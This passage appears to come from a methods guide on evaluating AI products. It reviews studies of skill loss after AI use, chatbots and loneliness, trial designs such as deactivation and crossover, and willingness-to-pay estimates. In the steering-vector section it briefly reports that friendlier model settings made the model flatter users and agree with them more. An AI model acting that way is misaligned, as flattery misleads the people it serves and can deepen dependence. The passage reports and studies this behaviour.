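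The table also shows why an evaluator shouldn't judge loss of ability by comparing users' scores with and without the tool. In the GPT Tutor classes, scores dropped by 33 points when students lost access to the tutor, about twice the drop in the GPT Base classes, even though GPT Tutor was the harmless one. The size of the drop depends mostly on how much the tool helped while students had it. To find out whether anyone lost ability, the evaluator needs to compare users' scores without the tool to the scores of classes that never had the tool.

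Students didn't notice any of this. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam. Because the exam came in the same session as the practice, the study didn't measure how long the loss lasted.

### Losses after ten minutes and after two years

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a loss after even shorter use. They recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three online experiments. One group solved problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given the model each solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 10 to 15 minutes the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone had to solve three more problems alone.

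| | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, control | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues had no baseline test, so they excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, along with those who failed an attention check. A weak participant with AI could solve 3 problems by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 41 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so the weaker participants who remained were mostly in the AI group. They saw the problem and gave everyone a short unaided test at the start of the second experiment. The gap shrank from 16 points to 6,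 and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

The AI group probably did worse without the chatbot because most of them had not really practised, while the control group had just worked through a dozen problems. Ten minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to have made adults forget how to add fractions. Some people may also have been reluctant to do by hand what a machine had been doing for them, especially since there was no penalty for a wrong or missing answer. Liu and colleagues worry most about this loss of persistence, because learning anything difficult depends on it. But they only tested people straight away, so the reluctance might not have lasted until the next morning.

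Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) studied 52 engineers who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who learned with AI did substantially worse on a later test without it, according to Contractor and Reyes's *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is uncertain. A trial with 52 people in two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.8 standard deviations or more. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) Few educational programmes have effects close to that size.

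The blog post *The word permanent isn't in the paper* (2026) describes a trial by Barcaui with a longer follow-up. Business students in Brazil who had used ChatGPT to study a course on AI remembered 11 percentage points less than the control group about six weeks later. Annoyance at losing the tool can't explain a gap that long afterwards.

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) has the longest record, covering 30 months of school results for 26,811 pupils aged roughly 12 to 18 in one county in central China. Pupils were not randomly assigned to use chatbots. They took them up at different times, and the researchers compared the change in each adopter's scores with the change over the same months among pupils who never adopted them. Within about six months of starting, adopters' homework scores rose by 18% and their time on each assignment fell from 64 minutes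 to about 45, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%.

The entrance exams for high school and college cover several years of material, and the loss on them took longer to build up. After two years it reached 24% on the high-school exam and 18% on the college exam. If this pattern is real, a trial that lasts an afternoon or even a term will underestimate how much pupils eventually lose.

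Because pupils chose when to start, something else might have pushed them towards AI and lowered their marks at the same time. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives the example of parents leaving to work in another region. Strömberg and colleagues answer this well by showing that adopters and non-adopters had nearly identical scores before adoption, and that the scores of only five pupils who weren't using AI fell by more than 20% over a comparable period. The starting dates are less reliable because pupils reported them from memory in a June 2025 survey, although their teachers had told them to check when they had registered.

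The size of the effect is the main reason for doubt. A 20% fall is 1.4 standard deviations of the pupils' average scores, while a leading trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria, which the World Bank uses for comparison, found a gain of 0.31 standard deviations. The 1.4 figure is partly an artefact, because averaging seven to nine subjects for each pupil narrows the spread of scores. Measured against the spread within a single subject, the loss is about half as large. That is still a large loss to result from saving 19 minutes per assignment, and it would be good to see the same result from another county.

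Even so, this study comes closer than any other here to showing a same-person trade-off. Exam results fell mainly among the 81% of AI users who finished their homework faster than the fastest pupils without AI and got the high marks one would expect from a chatbot.

### Trials in which students learned more

Contractor and Reyes ran their own trial, with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States, and got the opposite result. Students had 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, the group with access scored 7.2 percentage points above the control group's 56.3%. On an unannounced test a week later, also without AI, they were still 3.9 points above the control group's 50.0%. The essays they wrote without AI at that second session were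 also better than the control group's, by 0.24 standard deviations.

Neither later result is quite significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.068 for the test and 0.083 for the essay). For the test, the data are compatible with anything from no lasting gain to one of about 8 points. But the later test result is easier to interpret than the immediate one, because nobody broke the rules in the second session. During the first test, students with AI access broke the rules more often, and leaving out everyone who admitted it reduces the immediate gain from 0.28 SD to 0.15.

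*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), a discussion paper from the IZA Institute of Labor Economics, describes an experiment in Berlin that tested whether students should have to read on their own before they get help. The researchers gave 334 university students a baseline test and then 25 minutes to study a passage from an economics textbook. Some students had only the text, some had an AI tutor throughout, and some got the tutor after ten minutes. The researchers had predicted that having to read first would help.

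Students who had the tutor throughout beat the control group by 0.34 SD, while those who had to wait beat it by 0.13 SD, which could easily be chance. The abstract calls the difference between the two kinds of access significant, but at p = 0.066 it is only marginally so. It is fair to conclude that the tutor helped, but there is no sign that the waiting period did. These results all come from a test taken immediately after studying.

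Some students may benefit from AI without learning more. UMass Amherst describes a comparison by the economist Christian Rojas and his colleagues in which a class that could use AI had the same exam scores and final grades as a class that couldn't, but spent less time on homework and exam preparation. An evaluator who recorded only exam results would find no effect and miss the value of the time students saved.

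Gains are the more common finding. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other experiments that gave learners AI and then tested them without it, and found an average gain of 0.19 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). That average deserves some caution because many researchers in this field test purpose-built tutors rather than the ordinary chatbots most students use.

### What separates the gains from the losses

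The results seem to depend on whether the tool does the part of the work that teaches. People learn mathematics largely by solving problems, which GPT Base would do for them. In Berlin, the tutor could explain the text, but students had no assignment for it to do. The Middlebury students could have had ChatGPT write the whole essay, but most didn't. Using the chat logs, Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of users as working with the AI (mainly by asking for explanations), 9% as having it do the work, and 27% as doing both.

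The students who had the AI do the work submitted much better essays than the control group on the day and slightly worse ones a week later. This fits the explanation well, but the group was only six students, or 9% of about 70 users.

Liu and colleagues have larger groups. In their second experiment, participants who said they had used the AI mainly for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% of those who had asked for hints and 77% of the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, and this seems to affect the comparison a great deal. The 37 people in the AI group who said they had never used it solved 89%, 12 points more than the control group, although both had worked alone. The baseline test had not shown a difference between these two groups, but its questions were easy. So people who turn down help seem to be more able or more motivated to begin with,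 and the same may be true of people who ask for hints.

Contractor and Reyes therefore looked for experiments that randomly chose which people to steer towards better ways of using the same tool, and found six. In four of them, the steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, a structured tutor did no better than ChatGPT, and in the other, written advice reduced copying but did not improve exam results.

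One of the four is the Turkish trial, in which GPT Tutor classes did 5 points better on the exam than GPT Base classes. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and instructions to give hints, while GPT Base had neither. The hints probably mattered more, because although GPT Base often made errors of logic, students' loss on an exam problem was hardly any larger when the tool had been error-prone on the matching practice problem. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used GPT Base as a crutch. Anyone building guardrails should still test them. The waiting period in Berlin was also a guardrail, and students who had to wait sent a burst of long messages as soon as they got access, which may have interrupted their reading.

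Time spent studying is another plausible cause. In Berlin, students couldn't end the study session early. At Middlebury they could, but most used the full 35 minutes, and those with AI access studied for about as long as the control group. They spent less of the session writing and more reading. Pupils in China could stop when the homework was done, and those who spent as long on it as non-users had only small losses. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result doesn't imply that widespread AI use will raise learning, because many students probably use it to save time. The class at UMass Amherst saved time without doing worse, so studying less needn't be harmful if students drop the least useful hours.

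Rewards also differed between the studies. In Berlin and at Middlebury, students could earn money for each right answer on the unaided test, which gave them a reason to learn. Liu and colleagues paid everyone the same amount regardless of their performance. Most homework is closer to the flat payment, because the student gets the mark whether or not she learned anything.

There are so few trials, and they differ in so many ways, that nobody can say how much each difference contributes to the split in their results. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of studies in universities, found no significant difference by length of use, type of task, platform or version of the model. This is a reason not to attribute the split to one trial using an older model than another. The meta-analysis didn't compare how people used the tool, so it doesn't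 count against that explanation.

A tool can also help some people in a trial and harm others. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) had 132 adults solve logic puzzles alone, then with optional help, then alone again. Each puzzle involved putting six objects in order, and one version of the help revealed the positions of three. This help raised scores while it was available but made no significant difference on average afterwards. In the final test, people who had started out strong placed 5.19 objects correctly per minute, compared with 4.82 for strong people who never had help. Those who had started out weak placed 2.63, compared with 3.36 for weak people who never had help. Each of these groups had only about 20 people, so the pattern might be due to chance. Without the baseline test, an evaluator could not detect it.

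### If the tool is always there

A natural objection is that a user's unaided score doesn't matter if she will always have the tool. Few people can do long division quickly any more, and they manage because they carry a calculator.

How far this is right depends on how often she has to do without. Suppose the tool raises her score by 12 points whenever she has it, and relying on it lowers her score by 18 points whenever she doesn't. If it is missing on a share *p* of occasions, then

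net effect = 12 × (1 − *p*) − 18 × *p* = 12 − 30*p*

This is zero when *p* is 0.4, so she breaks even if the tool is unavailable 40% of the time. In general, the break-even share is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. For GPT Base, with a gain of 13.7 points and a loss of 5.4, it is 72%. Few people are without their phone that often, so on this calculation the objection usually holds.

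However, the calculation treats every occasion as equally important, and the occasions without the tool, such as an exam or a job interview, are often the ones that matter most. Suppose the user has the tool 95% of the time. On average she gains 11.4 points from those occasions and loses 0.9 from the rest. Each unaided occasion would have to matter about 13 times as much as an aided one to cancel the gain. They probably don't matter that much for most office workers, but they do for a Chinese pupil, because the college entrance exam alone decides admission and homework doesn't count towards it.

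The loss may also grow. If it rises from 18 points to 30 after two years of use, the break-even share falls from 40% to 29%. Liu and colleagues add that some skills build on others. A child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, so the damage can spread to subjects that the withdrawal test didn't cover. This argument is stronger for children than for adults who already have the skill and choose to let it go.

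GPT Base also made mistakes, which students often failed to notice. Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer to each of their 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right only 51% of the time. The researchers' estimates imply that on a problem where the tool always made an error of logic, students who had it would score about 9 points lower during practice than students without AI. Current models would get nearly all of these problems right, but people now give AI much harder work, where mistakes are also harder to spot.

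A user who has lost the skill therefore also does worse while the tool is available. Suppose the tool is right nine times in ten, and she gains 15 points each time. The other time, she loses 15 points because she prevents most of the damage. Her average gain is 13.5 − 1.5 = 12 points, as before. If her skill fades and she now loses 45 points from each mistake, her average gain falls to 13.5 − 4.5 = 9 points. The break-even share drops from 40% to 33%, even though the tool is as reliable as it was.

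An evaluator can measure this by adding a final round in which both groups have the tool and a few of its answers are deliberately wrong. If the long-term users catch fewer of the wrong answers than the control group, they have lost a skill they need even when they have the tool. The remaining tasks test the objection fairly, because people who have used a tool for months may get more out of it than newcomers do. The control group needs a short lesson first, so that unfamiliarity with the interface doesn't lower its scores.

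### When the doctor loses the skill and the patient is harmed

Balancing gains on some occasions against losses on others makes sense when the same person experiences both, but a doctor treats different patients on different occasions. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who had begun using AI to look for precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, these doctors found such a growth 28.4% of the time before they had begun using it and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

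If the patients were otherwise alike, about 6 in every 100 went home with a growth that the same doctors would previously have found. The doctors lost the skill, but the missed growths can harm only the patients. The AI may have found more growths in other people, but that does not help the patients whose growths were missed. Averaging over all examinations would offset one person's harm with another person's gain, so evaluators should report detection with and without the AI separately.

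The study was observational, and comparing earlier and later examinations can mislead. The later patients might have been younger or healthier, or the doctors busier. If doctors chose when to use the AI, they might have kept it for the patients who seemed most likely to have growths, which would lower the detection rate among the rest without any loss of skill. Researchers could randomly choose which hospitals get the AI first, then compare unaided detection in both groups of hospitals over the same months. They would also need to choose the days without AI at random, so that doctors couldn't save the AI for difficult cases.

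## Varying how much and how long people use the tool

A withdrawal test works for algebra because an exam takes an hour and has right answers. Loneliness and attachment are harder to test. They change over weeks, they may depend on how much someone uses the product, and a companion chatbot that cheers a user up tonight could still leave her with fewer friends by spring. To measure such effects, evaluators have to control how much people use the product and for how long. There are four main ways to do it:

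| Design | Comparison | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving access | People who start, with people who don't | Effect of starting | Novelty, and a shortage of people who have never used AI |
| Deactivation | Existing users who stop, with users who carry on | Effect of stopping | Only people willing to stop will join |
| Dose | People with more, with people with less | How the effect changes with the amount | No "without", unless one dose is zero |
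| Crossover | Each person with herself, in periods with and without | Average difference within people | Effects of one period can last into the next |

Losing a tool does not simply reverse the effects of getting it. A person who gets a chatbot for the first time may spend two weeks playing with it, but a person who loses it after two years has to find other ways to do many small tasks and may have lost touch with the people they used to ask.

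### Asking people to start

For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (CESifo, 2026), Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. This group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), which puts the sample at 12,365, reports that they still rated the conversations as pleasant, more so than the control group did.

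The researchers' analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), gives reasons to expect either a good or a bad effect. Talking to an AI might help people put their worries into words, or it might keep them dwelling on their problems. The AI might also take their side in a quarrel and make them less likely to patch it up. The researchers planned for about 8,000 people to finish, enough to detect an average change of 0.06 standard deviations (SD), so a statistically clear rise in loneliness could be small.

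The registry entry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), specifies that the control group would continue its usual AI use. The trial therefore compares extra personal conversations with ordinary habits, and is not a pure test of starting to use AI. The control group also had no daily task, and thinking about one's problems every day for a month might make anybody gloomier, with or without a chatbot.

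Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and their colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text an unfamiliar fellow student, chat with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or, as the control group, write a one-sentence diary entry (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students who chatted with Sam were in a less negative mood afterward than the control group was after writing, but they ended up just as lonely.

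So Sam made no detectable difference compared with a diary, and did worse than a classmate. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) notes that the paired classmates met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, which gave them an advantage over Sam, and that few of the students were very lonely to begin with. Li suspects that people also need to give support, which they can't really do with a chatbot. In the chat logs, Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students expressed far less towards Sam than towards each other.

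*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial with a similar result. In it, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days, and the researchers found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

The best-known result in favour of chatbots comes from shorter experiments. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024) found that people felt less lonely after a single 15-minute chat, about as much as after talking to another person. The effect held up when people chatted daily for a week, as Knowledge at Wharton reports, and was largest when the researchers told the chatbot to be empathetic and friendly. Timing probably explains part of the disagreement, since a conversation can relieve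 loneliness for an hour without changing how lonely someone feels in general. The students with Sam also felt better just after chatting.

Trial size also matters. With about 99 students in each group, the UBC trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.4 SD, or perhaps 0.25 SD after adjusting for students' initial loneliness. If personal conversations with AI raise loneliness by 0.1 SD, the UBC trial would probably miss it, but a trial the size of the French one would almost certainly detect it.

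### Five doses of friendliness

An evaluator can vary one feature of a chatbot instead of comparing a chatbot with no chatbot. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how hard an AI tried to befriend its user. The study enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to the open model Llama-3.1-70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

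To set the dose, the researchers trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. Adding the full vector made the model joke, confide and claim to have feelings, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They also tested adding half, subtracting half and leaving the model unchanged, for a total of five doses with about 400 people on each. Participants couldn't undo the dose by asking the model to behave differently, which often works when researchers set its manner with written instructions. The researchers also separately randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

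Kirk and colleagues built the trial around a distinction from addiction research between "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, and "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette he will hardly enjoy. After each conversation, participants rated how likeable and engaging the AI was, which measured liking. The main measure of wanting was separation distress. Each Friday, participants rated how far they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over.

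The table compares the two friendly doses with the two cold ones. The first six rows are differences on 100-point scales.

| Outcome | Friendly minus cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first session | +11 |
| Engaging, twentieth session | +4 |
| Separation distress | +6.0 |
| Feeling that the AI understands me | +10.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Mood straight after a conversation | +2.5 |
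| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |

People enjoyed the friendly versions less over time. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for those versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. The lift in mood after each chat also shrank. Separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and faster for the friendlier versions. Yet emotional and social health at the end did not depend on how friendly the AI had been, and the intervals are narrow enough to rule out anything but a very small effect.

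The rise in separation distress is less convincing than the 6-point difference between doses. The rise came mostly from the final week, when "finished this week" also meant losing the AI for good. The difference between doses doesn't have this problem, because everyone was about to lose the AI.

Average liking and average wanting could also move in opposite directions because liking changed in some people and wanting changed in others. Kirk and colleagues checked this by estimating a trend in both for each participant. In 23% of people, liking fell while wanting rose, the pattern the researchers associate with dependency. Another 45% liked and wanted the AI more over time, 18% liked and wanted it less, and 14% liked it more but wanted it less. The 23% is rough because it counts people whose trends were barely different from zero and includes the jump in the final week. The comparison between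 randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who had a friendly AI rather than a cold one, one more person showed the dependency pattern. With a friendly AI and emotional topics, compared with a cold AI and politics, there was one more for every 11 people.

At the end, participants could leave at once or spend a few unpaid minutes saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% said goodbye. This choice is a useful check on the questionnaires because people had to give up their own time to say goodbye. However, the share who did so did not differ on average between the friendly and cold versions.

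Enjoyment, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked when the researchers added half the vector and were lower when they added all of it, so an evaluator who tested only the two extremes would have missed the largest effects. The same team scored 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025 and found them getting friendlier. The typical 2025 model was equivalent to adding 0.28 of the vector, more than halfway from the untouched Llama to the peak. Adding more of the vector also made the model flatter people and agree with them more, so some of the effects may come from flattery rather than friendliness.

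### Why a dose trial needs a zero

Every participant in this trial talked to an AI for a month, so the result for emotional health shows that a friendly AI was no better than a cold one, but not whether using AI made a difference. Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing this in another trial, in which 1,506 people from the same pool had one session and then no further conversations with the study's AI for a month. People who had discussed emotional topics every weekday ended up with about the same emotional health as those people (a difference of 0.01 SD, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.07). People who had debated politics were better off by 0.09 SD.

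So the abstract's statement that four weeks of AI use "conferred no discernible benefit" fits the emotional conversations but not the political ones. The reported interval for the political result, 0.08 to 0.25, isn't centred on the estimate of 0.09, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint. More importantly, people weren't randomly assigned to the trials, and those who sign up for a month of daily sessions may differ from those who sign up for one session. Topics were randomly assigned within the month-long trial, however, and people with emotional topics ended up 0.06 SD worse off than people with political ones.

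*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The trial randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. In an earlier version of the paper, Fang and colleagues reported that loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across the whole trial. Because every group used a chatbot, they couldn't tell whether the chatbot or the time of year caused these changes.

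They did find that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes on all four measures. But participants chose how long to chat beyond a required minimum of five minutes a day, and their daily averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes. Lonely people might just chat more. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month survey in four countries which suggests that loneliness leads to chatbot use and chatbot use leads to more loneliness. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and linked sustained companionship to lower well-being, but only 439 of its 1,182 participants answered the second survey. Randomly assigning daily minutes, for example by capping some people at 5 and others at 30, would separate the effect of use from any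 tendency of lonely people to chat more.

The number of sessions raises the same difficulty. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people ask an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days, and concluded that repeated exposure changed how close people felt to the AI more than personalisation did. But the study randomised only personalisation. Everyone had five sessions, so there was no comparison group with fewer.

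Heavy emotional use may also be too rare for a general trial to detect. OpenAI analysed nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and found that emotional engagement was uncommon and concentrated in a small group of users. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) warns that the impact on such a group "may not be noticeable when averaging overall platform trends". A trial can address this problem by deliberately recruiting heavy users.

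### Taking ChatGPT away for two weeks

A deactivation experiment is the practical way to create a zero dose for people who already use AI every day. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. For 84% of participants, the most frequent use was productivity, not companionship.

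| Outcome | 14 days minus one day, in SD | p |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | 0.58 |
| Loneliness, two weeks after the break | −0.16 | 0.02 |

Emotional state and broader well-being did not change significantly. The abstract also lists more time spent socialising. The average increase was not quite significant (p = 0.08), but the gap between the groups widened significantly over the fortnight.

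Zhao and colleagues think AI replaces small exchanges between people. Someone who can't ask ChatGPT for a recipe may ring her mother and get more from the call than the recipe. In written answers at the end of the break, about 8% of the treatment group's responses mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. About 42% described better social interactions, 42% little or no change, and 9% worse or mixed ones. But participants can't know what their fortnight would have been like with ChatGPT.

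This result fits the French one, since people who took up personal conversations became lonelier and people who gave up mostly practical ones became less lonely. But the two effects concern different uses, so they should not be added together.

The trial does not show whether the break left people better off on balance. Working time stayed the same, but Zhao and colleagues did not measure output, so people may have got less done in those hours. Participants presumably lost something, since they were paid to stop.

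The $40-a-week payment also shaped who took part, because it excluded anyone who relied on ChatGPT too heavily to give up AI for that amount. These may be the users for whom a break would do the most good or the most harm. Within the trial, loneliness fell more among people with older accounts than among newer users, while minutes of daily use made no difference. People who signed up early probably differ from later users in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that the harm builds up over the years.

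Participants also knew which group they were in, and someone who has just gone two weeks without AI may want to believe that it did her good. Giving the control group a one-day break was meant to reduce this problem, but a one-day break is easy to tell from a two-week one. The lack of any change in emotional state is mildly reassuring, because people inclined to report benefits would probably have reported better moods too. Those who complied with the longer break also received an $80 bonus, against $5.71 for the control group, and the extra money could have affected the results by paying for things like evenings out.

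The follow-up is weaker evidence than the main result because only 442 of the 625 participants answered it (76% of the treatment group and 66% of the control group). So about one in seven of the treatment group's answers came from people whose counterparts in the control group had dropped out. To create the whole 0.16 difference, these people would need to have been about 1.2 SD less lonely than the rest of their group, even after adjusting for loneliness at the start, which is implausible. But a gap of about 0.2 SD, which is quite possible, would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

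It is also unclear whether the effect grew after the break, since the estimates of 0.10 and 0.16 SD are well within each other's margin of error. The sample was planned to detect effects of 0.3 SD. If the true effect during the break is 0.10 SD, an identical trial would have only about a 60% chance of finding a significant result.

### Comparing each person with herself

All these trials compare different people. In a crossover trial, everyone spends one period with the tool and one without, and the lottery decides only the order. Each person's stable characteristics then cancel out, which saves a great many participants. If the correlation between a person's scores in the two periods is *r*, a trial that compares two separate groups needs

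2 / (1 − *r*)

times as many people for the same precision. With a correlation of 0.8, that is ten times as many. A baseline questionnaire recovers much of the difference and brings the figure down to 2 × (1 + *r*), or 3.6 times.

The saving depends on the first period having no effect on the second. Statisticians call such a lasting effect carry-over, and Zhao and colleagues' results show how much damage it can do. Suppose that a two-week break lowers loneliness by 0.10 SD, and that people are still 0.16 SD less lonely two weeks after going back to ChatGPT. A crossover trial with two-week periods would then produce these scores, compared with ordinary use:

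| Order | First period | Second period | Break minus use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use, then break | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Break, then use | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.06 |

The average of the last column is −0.02, so the trial's estimate would be a fifth of the true effect. In the second group, the break looks harmful because its benefit carries over into the period that is supposed to represent ordinary use. In general, the estimate is off by half of the carried-over effect.

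The usual remedy is a longer gap between the periods. In a drug trial, patients wait until the drug has left the body. People who already use ChatGPT would return to their normal habits until the effect of the break has worn off. Nobody knows how long that takes. Judging by the follow-up, two weeks would be too short, but with a gap of several months, more participants would drop out and the study would overlap with holidays or exams.

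If an effect doesn't wear off, no gap between periods is long enough to remove it. According to Petrova, a third of the UBC students who texted each other swapped contact details at the end, and they can't go back to being strangers for a second period. Similarly, a pupil who has learned fractions from an AI tutor will still know them in the next period.

The evaluator can also ignore the second period and compare the two groups before anyone switches. In the example, this gives the correct −0.10. But this is an ordinary comparison of different people, and a trial planned as a crossover will usually have too few participants for that. The evaluator also observes each person only with the tool or only without it, and so can't tell who gained and who lost.

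The evaluator should decide which analysis to use before she sees the data, rather than test for carry-over first and drop the second period only if the test detects it. The test compares one group's combined scores with the other's. Because that is a comparison between different people, it has little power in a trial sized for a crossover, and it will often miss carry-over that is large enough to distort the result. She should avoid a crossover altogether for outcomes that are likely to last.

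### Switching one person back and forth

If the effects do fade quickly, one person can switch many times. Suppose a woman wants to know whether the score from her sleep tracker makes her tired. She divides 12 weeks into six pairs, and a coin toss decides in which week of each pair the app hides the score. She records her tiredness every day, calculates the difference between the two weeks in each pair, and averages the six differences. This design comes closer than any other to measuring the effect on a single user. She can also record her worry and her bedtime, so that gains and losses are measured in the same person.

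Her estimate will be rough. If her weekly tiredness normally varies with a standard deviation of 5 points on a 100-point scale, six pairs of weeks can only establish a difference of about 7 points or more. That is enough to detect a strong reaction to the score, but not an effect as small as the one on loneliness. Even without carry-over, and even if one person's loneliness varied from week to week by only half as much as it varies between people, she would need about 200 pairs of weeks, or nearly eight years, to detect a change of 0.10 SD.

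## Finding out what users would trade

A trial can show that an assistant saves a user several hours a month and makes her more anxious, but not whether she would accept that trade. To judge that, the evaluator has to learn from users how much each effect matters to them relative to the others. Economists usually ask for these values in money, because it puts hours, grades and worry on a single scale.

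### Prices for getting a product and for losing it

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would pay to have something. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the smallest payment for which she would give it up. Both are ways of measuring two quantities from welfare economics. The compensating variation of a change is the sum of money that, once the change has happened, returns a person to the well-being she started with. The equivalent variation is the sum that would affect her well-being as much as the change, if she got or lost the money instead. Applied to a product that people like, they work out as follows:

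| | Compensating variation | Equivalent variation |
|---|---|---|
| She has the product and may lose it | Smallest payment she would accept to give it up (WTA) | Most she would pay to keep it (WTP) |
| She doesn't have it and may get it | Most she would pay to get it (WTP) | Smallest payment she would accept to go without it (WTA) |

The compensating variation is usually the natural choice because its baseline is the person's current situation. It corresponds to willingness to accept (WTA) for someone who already uses the product and willingness to pay (WTP) for someone who doesn't. If the product has serious drawbacks, a non-user's WTP can be negative, meaning she would use it only if paid.

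People generally ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. One reason is that a person can't pay money she doesn't have. A student with $30 a month to spare can't offer more than $30 for an AI tutor, even if she would refuse $200 to give it up. An evaluator who compares what current users would accept to give up a product with what newcomers would pay to get it may therefore conclude that the product benefits current users more, even when it benefits both groups equally.

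### What Americans want for a month without AI

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American users of generative AI in July 2025 and March 2026, with 1,491 and 1,908 usable responses. The survey asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, for one month for a payment. Each person saw one offer, chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. From the share who accepted at each price, the researchers fitted a curve estimating the share of users who would keep their access at each price up to $500. The median willingness to accept (WTA) is the price at which half would accept, and the mean is the area under the curve.

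In March 2026 the mean was $124.50 a month and the median was $11.40. The researchers multiplied the mean by 115 million adult users and by 12 months to get a total value of $172 billion a year. The same calculation for July 2025, with a mean of $98 and 98 million users, gives $116 billion. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's online tracker, *What is generative AI worth?*, adds a later survey, with a total of $183 billion for July 2026. Individual valuations fell slightly between March and July 2026, so the latest rise came from growth in the number of users.

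The mean is eleven times the median because a few people value AI very highly. About 12% refused even $500. The calculation counts each of them at $500, which contributes about $60 of the $124.50. If their true average were $1,000, the mean would be about $185. At the median value, the total for 115 million users would be only $16 billion a year. The mean is the right figure for calculating a total, but it is a poor guide to the typical user, who would give up every AI tool for a month for about $11.

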